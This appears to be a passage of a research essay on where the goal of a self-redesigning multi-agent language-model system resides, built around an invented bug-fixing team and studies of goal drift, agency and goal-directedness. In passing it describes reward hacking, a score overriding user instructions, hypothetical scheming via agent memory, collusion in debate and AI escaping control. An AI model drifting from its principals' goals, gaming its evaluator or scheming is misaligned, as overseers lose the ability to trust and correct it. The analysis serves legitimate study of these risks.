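# Where the goal of a multi-agent language-model system resides, and how restructuring the system can move it

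## Multi-agent language-model systems that redesign themselves

A multi-agent language-model system is a computer program that divides a task among several processes, each running a language model (the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT or Claude, which takes in text and produces more) under its own instructions. One process might draw up a plan, another write code, and another look for mistakes. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists software engineering, scientific research, health care and financial analysis among the fields where such systems have had success. At first people designed these systems by hand, and many still do. Recently, language models have begun to design them too, writing the instructions for other language models, choosing how many to use and which one makes the final decision, and revising these choices when the results are poor.

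The behaviour of such a system depends on the task the user gave it, but also on instructions the user didn't write, on a division of labour that may have changed recently, and on the score used to select that division of labour. It is therefore unclear what the system's goal is and where in the system it resides.

### Agents, role prompts and topology

An agent is one language-model process with its own instructions, its own context (the text available to the model when it produces its next step) and its own permitted actions, such as editing a file or running a program. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people and programs design these systems, describes an agent by its instruction, context, tools, and model, including the model's settings. Two agents can run the same model. The role prompt, which describes one agent's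 part in the system, is then most of what makes one a planner and the other a reviewer. The task prompt states what the user wants the whole system to do, and not every agent is guaranteed to receive it.

The topology of a system is the answer to four plain questions: which agents exist, who sends messages to whom, in what order, and whose output counts as final. (Yue and colleagues keep the word for the communication pattern alone and call the larger thing workflow structure. The larger sense is more useful for thinking about goals, since the right to the last word can matter more than who talks to whom.)

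Take an invented case. A company runs a software-repair team and gives it the task prompt "fix the bug without changing the public interface". The public interface is the set of functions, inputs and outputs that other people's programs rely on. The bug is a date function that crashes on 29 February. The team can run the tests that come with the code, and the company keeps a further set of hidden tests to itself, so that no coder can write a patch that merely satisfies them. It scores the team by the share of hidden tests that the repaired code passes. The team has existed in three versions:

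- Version A has a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer. The planner splits up the work, the coder writes a patch, the tester runs the tests, and the reviewer compares the public interface before and after. The patch ships when the reviewer approves it.
- Version B merges the tester and the reviewer into one verifier, which approves a patch when the tests pass.
- Version C has three coders. Each writes a patch, and the patch that wins a majority of their votes ships.

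Suppose a coder finds an easy repair that happens to delete an optional time-zone setting from the date function. No test, visible or hidden, uses the setting, but customers' programs do. In version A, the reviewer notices and sends the patch back. In version B, the patch ships because every test passes. In version C, the outcome depends on how the coders vote. The task prompt is identical in all three versions.

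### How a system comes to redesign itself

A person or a language-model process could have turned version A into version B. A language-model process that does this is a meta-agent, which writes or rewrites the role prompts and topology of other agents, and sometimes its own. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) includes a working designer prompt, adapted from an earlier system called AFlow. The prompt gives the model an existing graph, in which the nodes are agents and the edges are flows of information, and allows it to "add, modify, or delete nodes, edges, or prompts". Its recommended techniques include review, revision, and generating several answers followed by a vote. These options cover every change in the repair team's history. Getting from A to B takes one deleted node and one rewritten role prompt, and a majority vote like version C's is among the recommended techniques.

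The meta-agent needs some way to tell whether a change helped. This is the work of the evaluator: the test, score or judge that decides which designs or outputs the system keeps. Yue and colleagues sort the evidence that evaluators use into four kinds, namely scores on the task, checks by a verifier (does the code run, does the file have the right format), preferences between rival outputs, and comments drawn from the record of a run. They also give a schematic formula for what most of the search is after. For an input *x* and the record τ of a run on that input, the designer looks for the system with the highest average value of

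R(τ; x) − λC(τ),

where R is the quality of the result, C is what the run cost in computation, time or money, and λ sets how much quality a unit of cost is worth. For the repair team R is the share of hidden tests passed. If B passes more of them than A at the same cost, B replaces A. In some research systems the whole loop runs by itself, as in ADAS (short for Automated Design of Agentic Systems), where a meta-agent writes complete systems as code and archives the ones that score well.

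Even for performance alone, it is hard to tell which part of a redesign caused an improvement. Fan and colleagues complain that researchers adjust organisational structure by trial and error, and that a bigger team usually also uses more computation, which could by itself explain the gain. They propose dividing the team's performance by the best that a single agent achieves on the same budget, and crediting the collaboration only if the ratio exceeds one. Attribution is presumably harder still for goals, because a fall in performance lowers the score, but a change in the team's goal may leave the score unchanged or raise it, as with the time-zone setting.

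Design time is when the system is rewritten, and run time is when a given version does its task. If a meta-agent tests versions overnight on a hundred old bugs, that is design time, and version B's work on this morning's bug is run time. Yue and colleagues make a related distinction between static methods, which fix a reusable template before deployment, and dynamic methods, which choose, generate or edit part of the structure for a particular run. A rule such as "if the search fails, try once more" is still static, because the branch was in the template from the start. Adding a new verifier halfway through a job, after seeing a coder fail, is dynamic. When a system changes itself mid-task like this, design time and run time alternate within a single task, and the version that finishes the job may differ from the one that began it.

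In late May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, brought this approach to a commercial product by releasing dynamic workflows, a feature of its programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) explains that Claude can now write its own harness, the program that starts the agents, passes them instructions and collects their results. Typical designs have one agent check another's output against a list of criteria, or have several agents attempt the same task while a judge picks the winner. The feature is partly meant to reduce what the company calls goal drift. An agent that works for a long time in one context has to summarise its own history, and each summary loses something, including constraints of the form "don't do X" in some cases. Dynamic workflows address this by dividing the work among separate agents with "focused, isolated goals".

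The clause about the public interface is such a "don't do X" constraint, and the cure, dividing up the work, exposes it to a different risk. The clause now has an effect only if the harness puts it into an agent's role prompt or into a check that is run. The user can at least look for it, because according to Anthropic's documentation the orchestration is an ordinary script that the user can read, edit, save and run again. The documentation distinguishes workflows from other ways of organising agents by "who holds the plan"; in a workflow, the plan is in the code. It also describes a mode in which an automatic classifier, instead of the user, reviews what the agents do. In that mode, a role prompt that the script passes to an agent does not count as a request from the user. So Anthropic's engineers have already had to separate what the user asked for from what the system told its own parts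 to do.

### Three questions in one

A goal, in the sense that matters for these systems, is what a system steers toward as circumstances change, as shown by how its behaviour adjusts. In *Five elements of group agency*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2023) gives the minimal example of a robot that sets fallen objects upright on a table. The robot has this goal because it does whatever is needed to stand the object up, whether that object is a bottle, a cup or a glass, near or far, large or small. In Pettit's view, a sunflower that follows the sun does not have a goal in this sense, because it copes with too little variation.

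"Where is the goal?" is easy to answer for one robot, but for the repair team it combines three questions, and an answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to another.

The bearer of a goal is whoever or whatever has that goal. The aim of fixing the date function could belong to the user, the company, the reviewer or the team as a whole. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) also uses "bearer" for whoever or whatever has agency. It separates human from non-human bearers and individual from collective ones, largely because people need to know whom to hold legally and morally accountable.

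The carrier is the part or pattern whose alteration changes what the system steers toward. Finding it requires changing the system and observing what happens. For example, if someone edits the reviewer's role prompt in version A so that the reviewer checks spelling in the comments, and the team then starts shipping patches that break customers' programs, the reviewer's prompt was at least part of the carrier.

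The referent consists of the states of the world that the goal's terms pick out as success. Which patches count as leaving "the public interface" unchanged? Perhaps the reviewer used to take its list of public functions from the code and now takes it from the manual. A function that customers use but the manual omits has dropped off the list. The reviewer has the same role prompt and the same veto as before, yet a patch that used to count as a failure now counts as a success. (Theorists have studied a more drastic relative of this under the name of ontological crises, in which an agent replaces the picture of the world that gave its goal a meaning.)

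Each of the three can change while the others stay the same. If the company sells the whole team, unaltered, to a competitor, the same patches still succeed and the same parts still make that happen, but the team now serves the competitor's aim.

### What it takes for a group to have a goal

It may seem odd to list the team as a possible bearer at all. Perhaps there are only agents with role prompts, and "the team's goal" is a figure of speech. Philosophers have had this argument about firms, courts and churches for decades, and the account that most discussions start from is the one Christian List and Philip Pettit gave in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. On this account a group is an agent in its own right if it meets three conditions. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, states them for agents in general:

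1. It has representational states, which encode how things are.
2. It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be.
3. It has a capacity to act on its environment on the basis of these states.

His example is a man who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The conditions do not mention brains or consciousness, so a firm can satisfy them, and perhaps a team of programs can too. Champagne (2014), reviewing the book, points out that on List and Pettit's view people can contribute to a group agent without being aware that it exists. He finds this unacceptable for human beings, but it is easier to accept for a coding agent that is given only one file and one instruction.

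A group can work together without being an agent itself. In List's example of a strike, the workers coordinate and bring about a joint effect, but the agents are still the individual workers. Pettit describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. Nothing about how they are organised settles what they would have done had the child been on a crumbling cliff. Pettit's corporation has procedures that settle such questions, and it keeps them as its staff come and go. By this standard, any one version of the repair team looks more like the corporation, since one can give it a different bug and see what it does. The comparison is weaker once a meta-agent is at work, because a meta-agent changes the procedures as well as the personnel.

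A group agent's goal also need not match any member's goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) illustrates this with a standard learning system made up of an actor and a critic. The actor picks the actions for which the critic predicts a high reward, and the critic's only goal is to predict accurately. Neither component is maximising the reward itself, but the pair behaves as though it were.

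There are serious doubts about ascribing intentions to such systems. Champagne objects that the observer does the ascribing and can do it to anything. Fourie reports an older objection from Manuel Velasquez, that only conscious individuals literally have intentions and groups have them merely "as if". Fourie also reports some theorists' view that agency belongs to living systems, which would rule out even a single language model. List replies to the first kind of doubt that if we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have provisional grounds for believing that it is one. It is debatable whether a four-agent repair team passes that test. But even if the team only behaves as if it wanted the interface left alone, some alteration would make it stop behaving that way, so we can still ask what carries the goal.

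The location of the goal matters because of the second condition, which concerns motivational states. The team's representational states are fairly easy to check, since the planner's notes and the tester's log describe the same code, and someone can run the program where they disagree. The capacity to act is also easy to find, because it belongs to whatever can release a patch. But several things in the team look like a motivational state. The task prompt mentions the interface, the verifier in version B responds to the tests the team can run, and the company counts hidden tests. When these diverge, running the code can't show which of them is correct. List and Pettit define the states by their role, so a state is motivational if it has the role of motivating action. Champagne calls the definition "not really helpful", and there is some justification for this criticism. The definition does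 at least imply that one has to find out which item in the system motivates action, and that the wording of a text is not enough to establish this.

A person hardly ever loses a goal overnight while keeping all the knowledge that served it. A meta-agent can cause the equivalent in a multi-agent system with one edit, by deleting the reviewer and keeping all the notes. The new version has the same information about the date function as the old one, but whether it still has the same goal depends on what the reviewer contributed.

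There are four plausible answers to the question of where the goal resides. In the first, the goal is the user's task, as written in the task prompt and passed on in the role prompts. In the second, it is the objective of the meta-agent, the process that decides the purpose of the other agents. In the third, it is the evaluator's score, which determines which designs are kept. In the fourth, it is a pattern in how the parts work together, which no single part contains.

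## How to test what a system's goal is

An experimenter can compare these four answers for a particular system by changing one candidate, leaving the others as they are, and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes to match. If the company rewrites the task prompt and the repair team keeps producing the same kind of patch, the task prompt was not steering it.

The new behaviour has to be what one would expect from a system pursuing the new value, so the experimenter needs to work out beforehand what that is. A garbled task prompt would change the patches too, probably for the worse, but this would not show that the team's goal was located in the prompt. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) uses the example of someone whose goal is to run the Boston marathon. If the goal comes to include avoiding injury, the runner still goes for practice runs but lengthens them only gradually.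 The paper also points out that combining two goals is different from combining the behaviours that each would produce on its own. A coder told only to fix the bug might delete the time-zone setting, and a coder told only to preserve the interface might do nothing, but a coder told to do both writes a different patch.

### Goals as aids to prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can consider its physical properties (the physical stance) or how its makers designed it to work (the design stance). We can also treat it as having beliefs and desires, and expect it to do what would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true (the intentional stance). In Dennett's view, we may ascribe a goal to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

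MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's view into a number. In their simplest example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. Someone who knows nothing about mice would give each direction a probability of one half. Someone who supposes that the mouse is after the cheese, but makes mistakes, would give the cheese side 0.8. One can score each prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did:

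- for the goal-based prediction, 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50
- for the random prediction, ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would get zero. To avoid assuming that a goal-directed system is perfect, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that a cheese-seeker could have, take the most random behaviour that achieves each level, and use whichever of these predicts the mouse best. (One odd consequence, which they acknowledge, is that a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also get 0.69.)

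A serious limitation of the score is that it describes only the situations in which someone observed the system. Suppose that on all hundred of the company's old bugs, the patches that pass the tests also leave the public interface unchanged. "The team is trying to pass the tests" and "the team is trying to protect the interface" then predict its behaviour equally well. The two hypotheses predict different behaviour only on a bug like the one in the date function, whose easy repair passes every test but breaks the interface. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, which predict well only while they happen to coincide with the true ones. They leave this to future work, but a method for it already existed.

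### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would choose a different price if it found out that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly does not, even though it is the perfect size for stopping the water, because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe.

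"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and by going left, with probability 0.3. An experimenter could reverse these two probabilities either by moving the cheese, so that it is on the right only one time in ten, or by changing the ice, so that the mouse slips three times in four. After either change, a cheese-seeking mouse should start going left. A mouse that went right only from habit would keep going right and fail both tests.

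The mouse has to be able to learn of the experimenter's change. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine that it plays the game many times, with the change applied in every round, so that it can adjust. If the experimenter interferes with a single round after the mouse has settled on a strategy, a failure to adapt shows only that the mouse did not know about the change.

The same approach can distinguish what a system pursues for its own sake from what it uses as a means. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that seeks only the cheese then has no reason to adapt to changes in how slippery the ice is. If it stops adapting, its position was only a means. If it still adjusts its choices so as to land on the right-hand square, being on that square was at least one of its goals.

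The paper's discussion of thermostats may be its most useful part for a system that redesigns itself. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat does not adapt, so by this definition it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to programs trained by trial and error, which usually stop adapting in this way once training ends. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. For the repair team, that process is the meta-agent and the evaluator at design time. The team's own agents are less rigid than a thermostat, since a language model can read about a change and respond to it. Still, an experiment on a finished team may give a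 different result from one that lets the redesign continue.

### From many agents to one

Kenton and colleagues' method identifies individual agents, but the repair team might have a goal that none of its members has. Jørgensen and colleagues, whose actor and critic were the earlier example of such a group, extended the method to groups. Their account has three steps.

The first step is to give every variable in the model a companion mechanism variable, which records the rule that determines the original variable's value. If the variable is the patch a coder writes today, its mechanism is the coder's way of turning bug reports into patches. An experimenter can then change one mechanism and see whether the others change in response.

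The next step is to define a rational response. Choose a utility function U, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and call a setting of all the other mechanisms a context. A mechanism responds rationally to U if, in every context c, the rule *s* that it adopts is one of those that maximise

E[U | *s*, c],

the expected utility of following that rule in that context. (The framework also allows other standards of rationality, but this is the main one.) The phrase "in every context" makes this a demanding condition, because it covers circumstances that may never arise unless an experimenter creates them.

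The last step is abstraction, which connects a detailed model of many agents to a simpler model with one. Each variable in the simple model stands for one or more variables in the detailed model, and the simple model may leave some out. The researcher also specifies how to translate outcomes and interventions from the detailed model to the simple one. The researcher can then intervene in the detailed model, let all its parts respond, and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention first and carry it out in the simple model. The simple model is a valid abstraction if both routes give the same probabilities for every intervention that has a translation. It is a strong abstraction if, in addition, every intervention in the simple model corresponds to one in the detailed model. In this framework, the group is a collective agent if the single decision-maker in a valid simple model responds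 rationally to some utility function.

The actor and critic show how this works. The actor chooses action 0 or action 1. The world then enters state 0 or state 1, and a reward of 1 may follow. The critic announces a predicted reward for each action, and its utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is its prediction for the chosen action. The actor's utility is simply Y. Let *s*ₐ be the probability of state 1 after action *a*, and let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. The critic's best prediction for action *a* is

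Q(*a*) = *r*₀(1 − *s*ₐ) + *r*₁*s*ₐ.

Suppose the chance of state 1 is 0.2 under action 0 and 0.9 under action 1. An experimenter can then move the reward from one state to the other:

| | Reward only in state 1 | Reward only in state 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's value for action 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Critic's value for action 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Actor's choice | action 1 | action 0 |

The pair acts to maximise expected reward, although neither part has the reward as its utility. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any values of the four probabilities. A simpler model that replaces the pair with a single agent maximising expected reward gives the same actions under every intervention it can represent. Kenton and colleagues had already proposed the single-agent model, partly because a careless model of the two parts can lead a safety analyst to wrongly conclude that the system has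 no incentive to influence the state of the world.

The example also shows that "leave the others as they are" is ambiguous: it can mean not altering the other parts, or keeping them from changing at all. Suppose the experimenter moves the reward to state 0 but freezes the critic, so that it still outputs 0.2 and 0.9. The actor continues to choose action 1 and now gets a reward only one time in ten. The reward influences the actor only through the critic, and the freeze blocked that route, so anyone who ran only this experiment would wrongly conclude that the reward has nothing to do with the system's goal. To find out whether a candidate steers the whole system, the experimenter should change only the candidate and let the other parts respond. Freezing the other parts shows whether the candidate has any influence that does not pass through them. Both experiments are worth running on a system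 that redesigns itself, because so much of the influence on it is indirect.

Another test is to tamper with the critic. If the reward is in state 1 and the critic is altered to output one minus its true estimate, its values become 0.8 and 0.1. The actor then chooses action 0, and the pair avoids the reward it used to seek. The pair's goal therefore resides partly in the critic.

Jørgensen and colleagues also have a result that rules out collective goals in some cases. Roughly, a system can't adapt as a whole if none of its parts adapt. They call an agent non-trivial if the way it turns inputs into actions differs between at least two contexts. Suppose the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one and never lumps together different inputs to the decision. Suppose also that the mechanisms behind the collective decision are all independent, meaning that each stays the same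 however the others change. Then the collective decision-maker is not a non-trivial agent.

The assumption about inputs excludes false alarms. For example, a guard might always admit people with red badges and always refuse people with blue ones. If the model records only whether a visitor has a badge, a change in the proportion of red badges will look like a change in the guard's policy. For language models, the harder question is whether the mechanisms are independent. The answer depends on how the modeller chooses to describe the repair team, which the theorem doesn't specify. If the modeller treats everything an agent reads as input, a finished version of the team consists of fixed rules, and the theorem applies to it. If the modeller treats a notice such as "customers now use the time-zone setting" as a change in the agent's rule, the rules are no longer independent and the theorem doesn't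 apply.

### More than one goal fits

However many interventions one performs, some utility function will fit the results. A constant utility, which gives every outcome the same value, fits any behaviour because it makes every action equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge this and remark that such a description makes no false predictions only because it makes no substantive ones. Their definition of a non-trivial agent excludes systems that never adapt, like the rock, but a system that does adapt still counts as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility. So one has to reject the constant utility for a separate reason, which is that it predicts nothing.

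More interesting utilities can also be hard to tell apart. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed ideal routes through a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along its top row, and enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four. As the goal became easier to reach, the routes gave less evidence that they had been chosen to maximize the actual reward. A utility that rewarded only the nearest goal squares still fit well, so an observer who saw only the routes would have inferred a narrower goal than the one used to compute them.

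It is similarly hard to tell a system's means from its ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a final outcome only through an intermediate one, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the final one. The repair team affects customers only through the patch that ships, so its behaviour will seem at least as well suited to producing a certain kind of patch as to keeping customers' programs working. Kenton and colleagues' way of separating means from ends would help here. The company could tell the team that this patch will be archived and never installed, and then see which precautions the team drops.

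It is also unclear how well the formal method would work on language models, because Jørgensen and colleagues haven't tried it on them. An appendix only proposes doing so, for example to check whether two models that are supposed to argue against each other in a debate are colluding. The paper's formal models describe agents that have already settled into mutually consistent strategies, not how they got there. A team that rewrites itself mid-task may never settle. Its role prompts are also written in English, which is much harder to vary systematically than four probabilities.

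### Is there a fact of the matter?

Some researchers doubt that such tests discover anything about the system itself. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency is always relative to a set of prior choices, which they call a reference frame. To decide whether something is an agent, an observer has to draw a boundary around it, choose the variables that determine whether it is the source of its own actions, adopt a principle for recognising meaningful goals, and decide which changes in its behaviour count as adaptation. Different choices give different results. On one description, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. The choice of boundary causes the most obvious trouble for the repair team, because the meta-agent and the company's hidden tests could be counted as parts of the system or parts of its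 environment.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion with different arguments. They hold that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that the supposed measurements show only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their arguments is that we can always add another condition to a goal and get a different goal, and there is no general method for deciding between them. For example, a mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow.

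The formal methods are also hard to apply to a team of agents of realistic size. If two mice are racing for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, so the causal diagram contains a loop. Game theory offers ways to break the loop, but the modeller has to decide in advance whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

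Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. The networks were tiny and the tasks artificial, so the experiment does not rule out reading a goal from a system's internals. Their philosophical point is more persuasive. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. What it is searching for then depends partly on what the yellow things around it are, and inspecting the mouse alone would not reveal that.

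I think a company running the tests can best answer these objections by accepting that the results depend on a frame and stating the frame.

Once an experimenter has specified where the system ends, which variables matter and what would count as serving the new value, they can observe whether the patches change when the score does. Someone who would have chosen a different frame can still check the result. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible basis for choosing between frames, but leave the details to future work. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to treating measures of goal-directedness as useful heuristics, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations under varying constraints, which is close to what the interventionist test does.

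Finding the carrier of a goal also requires less than measuring goal-directedness in general. The company only needs to know whether changing the score redirects the team and whether changing the task prompt does. It can find this out without knowing how goal-directed the team is, or whether the team's goal is to fix the date function or to fix it by Friday. If no feasible intervention can distinguish two descriptions of the goal, choosing one over the other doesn't change what the company can predict.

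The reply doesn't remove the difficulty entirely, because physicists have exact rules for converting velocities between reference frames, but no one has supplied such rules for goals. Two equally predictive frames might place the team's goal in different parts of the system. The goal may well appear to lie in the evaluator's score if the frame includes the meta-agent, but in a role prompt if it includes only the finished team. The company should then report both results and the boundary that produced each.

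### Four interventions on the repair team

Before running any of these tests, the company should check that the team can serve the new value. A team that can't write a short patch will keep writing long ones whatever its goal is. The company should also repeat each test many times and on several bugs, since language models don't give the same output every time.

To test the task prompt, the company replaces its clause about the public interface with an instruction to remove the time-zone setting, and leaves the role prompts, the links between agents and the hidden tests unchanged. If version A begins to ship patches without the setting, the team is following the task prompt. If the reviewer keeps sending those patches back, the reviewer's role prompt has more influence than the task prompt. The company should then run the test again and let the meta-agent rewrite the role prompts for the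 new task, because the task prompt may affect the team only through those rewrites.

Testing the meta-agent's objective requires a property that neither the task prompt nor the hidden tests specify, such as the length of the patch. The company tells the meta-agent to design teams that write the shortest possible patches, and lets it redesign the team while the rest of the task and the scoring stay the same. Shorter patches on new bugs would be evidence that the objective matters. The company then stops the redesign and tells the meta-agent to aim for long patches instead. If the finished team still writes short ones, the objective influenced how the team was designed but does not control what it does at run time.

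To test the effect of the evaluator's score, the company leaves every instruction unchanged and adds hidden tests that fail unless the time-zone setting has been removed. Version B should behave as before unless someone redesigns it, because none of its agents can see the hidden tests. The company will therefore learn more by restarting the search for designs under the new score. If the surviving designs remove the setting even though the task prompt still forbids changes to the interface, the score has overridden the user's instructions.

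The last possibility is that the goal lies in how the parts work together. To test this, the company leaves every prompt and test untouched and changes only the links between the parts. In version A, it could let patches ship on the tester's approval and send the reviewer's verdict to a log that nobody reads. If patches that delete the setting start to ship, the arrangement was part of what protected the interface. This would not show that the team as a whole has a goal, since the reviewer might have carried the goal all along and only lost its veto. To show that the team has one, the company would need to find a utility function that would lead a single imaginary agent to make the same choices as the team, both on new bugs and after the patches' effects are changed, as the reward did for the actor and the critic.

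## The task prompt and role prompts as the goal

Most people who run a language-model system would look for its goal in the prompts they wrote. The company that owns the repair team would point to the task prompt, "fix the bug without changing the public interface", and an engineer who wanted more detail could read the role prompts. Few other machines contain a written statement of their goal that people can read. A neural network that plays chess, for example, contains no sentence about winning.

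### The case for stored text

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, make the clearest case for treating the goals written in an agent's prompts and files as its actual goals. They use "language agent" to mean a language model, a program that calls it repeatedly, and files of ordinary sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each resident starts with a written backstory that covers occupation, relationships and goals. The program records what a resident observes, picks out the important memories and has the model write a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day persuading people to vote for him.

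Their argument rests on four premises:

1. The agent's goals are sentences, stored where people can read them.
2. The program makes those sentences work as goals, because it passes them to the model whenever the agent forms a plan.
3. The model interprets the sentences with common sense, in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones.
4. The model doesn't add competing goals of its own.

If all four hold, anyone can learn the agent's goal by reading its files. The agent doesn't need real desires for this, as long as it behaves as though it had them.

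The view looks most attractive when compared with older ways of giving a machine a goal. Researchers once tried to train a program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over. One could tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and a model like GPT-4 can distinguish stacking from flipping. Another program learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it tended to go for the gem, because its training hadn't specified whether colour or shape mattered. A one-sentence instruction could specify this for a language agent. To illustrate how much this could matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from a 10 percent chance that advanced AI escapes human control with catastrophic results. Language agents would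 reduce that to 1.9 percent on their cautious assumptions and 0.05 percent on their bolder ones.

### The model that reads the text

A goal sentence affects a system only through the models that read it, and two models may form different plans from the same sentence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on the reader having common sense. That is safe enough for Lego bricks, but "the public interface" is harder to interpret. Two competent programmers with common sense could disagree about whether it includes the optional time-zone setting or only what the manual lists.

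Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini raise a hard case for their own view, in which a mining submersible, out of contact with people, meets an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They admit that the agent might go on mining, and that one could call this a failure to generalise its goal correctly. They reply that a human might do the same, and that the agent would probably still write down reasons people could understand. Both points seem right, but the second weakens their original claim, because an engineer would now have to read the agent's plans to find out what it took its goal to be.

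For the fourth premise, they consider an imaginary future model, GPT-10, that develops its own goals and plans a Valentine's Day party to promote them. They think this is unlikely because the model doesn't know that its outputs drive an agent, or how the agent is built. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could easily see it. The first reason is less plausible now, because a role prompt often tells a model exactly which part it plays in a larger system, and in Anthropic's dynamic workflows the model itself writes the harness.

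The point about memory still counts somewhat against secret schemes. But a model can change a prompt's effect without scheming. Its developers have trained it to be helpful and avoid harm, and it keeps these habits when given a prompt with different instructions.

### Pressure on a written goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well a language model keeps to a written goal by making it the portfolio manager of an imaginary firm called Apex Capital. The system prompt, which contains the standing instructions at the head of the model's context, gave it a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In each simulated quarter the model saw new prices and could buy and sell stocks. Some stocks served the written goal and the others served a competing one, so the model's purchases showed which goal it was following. To get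 a drift score, they took the share of the budget spent on stocks that served the written goal in an undisturbed run and subtracted the same share in a run under pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 percent gives a score of 0.2.

The pressure consisted of news about successful competitors, complaints from stakeholders, distracting technical questions, and praise once the agent had begun to drift. No message directly told the agent to change its goal. The experiment used four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and ran for 30 quarters. With a weak wording, which only stated the goal, the models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A strong wording added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that the agent should spend its whole budget on it and ignore the alternative. The strong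 wording significantly reduced drift for every model.

The few extra sentences in the strong wording changed what the agents bought, which supports the stored-text view. It also makes the weak-wording results ambiguous. A fund manager who is told to maximise profit, and then hears that stakeholders are upset about pollution, may reasonably conclude that the instruction was never meant to be absolute. Some of the "drift" under the weak wording could therefore have been the agents' interpretation of their instructions.

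The models also showed signs of trained habits. While designing the experiment, Arike and colleagues noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train into models. For example, an email about how the agent could help pension funds was more effective than a blunt demand.

A harder version, which always used the strong wording, first had the agent pursue profit as a temporary means to its environmental goal. The agent was supposed to notice when the fund met a set condition, then sell the polluting stocks and return to cutting emissions. The first phase lasted up to 64 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, and in the hardest conditions it kept only a little of the stock it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters. When Arike and colleagues combined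 this set-up with pressure and asked the agents at the end what their goal was, GPT-4o mini usually named something close to the competing goal, even though the sentence stating its original goal was still in its context.

The sentence's distance from the latest text does not seem to explain most of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one fragment of text, most of the drift disappeared. When they restored the messages to the agent but replaced its past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of those replies. Agents seem to continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

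A defender of the stored-text view could reply that the record of past actions is also text, and so is part of what sets the goal. But then nobody could learn the goal just by reading the goal sentence. They would also have to predict how much that sentence will influence a particular model's behavior relative to everything else in its context.

### Drift passed on through context

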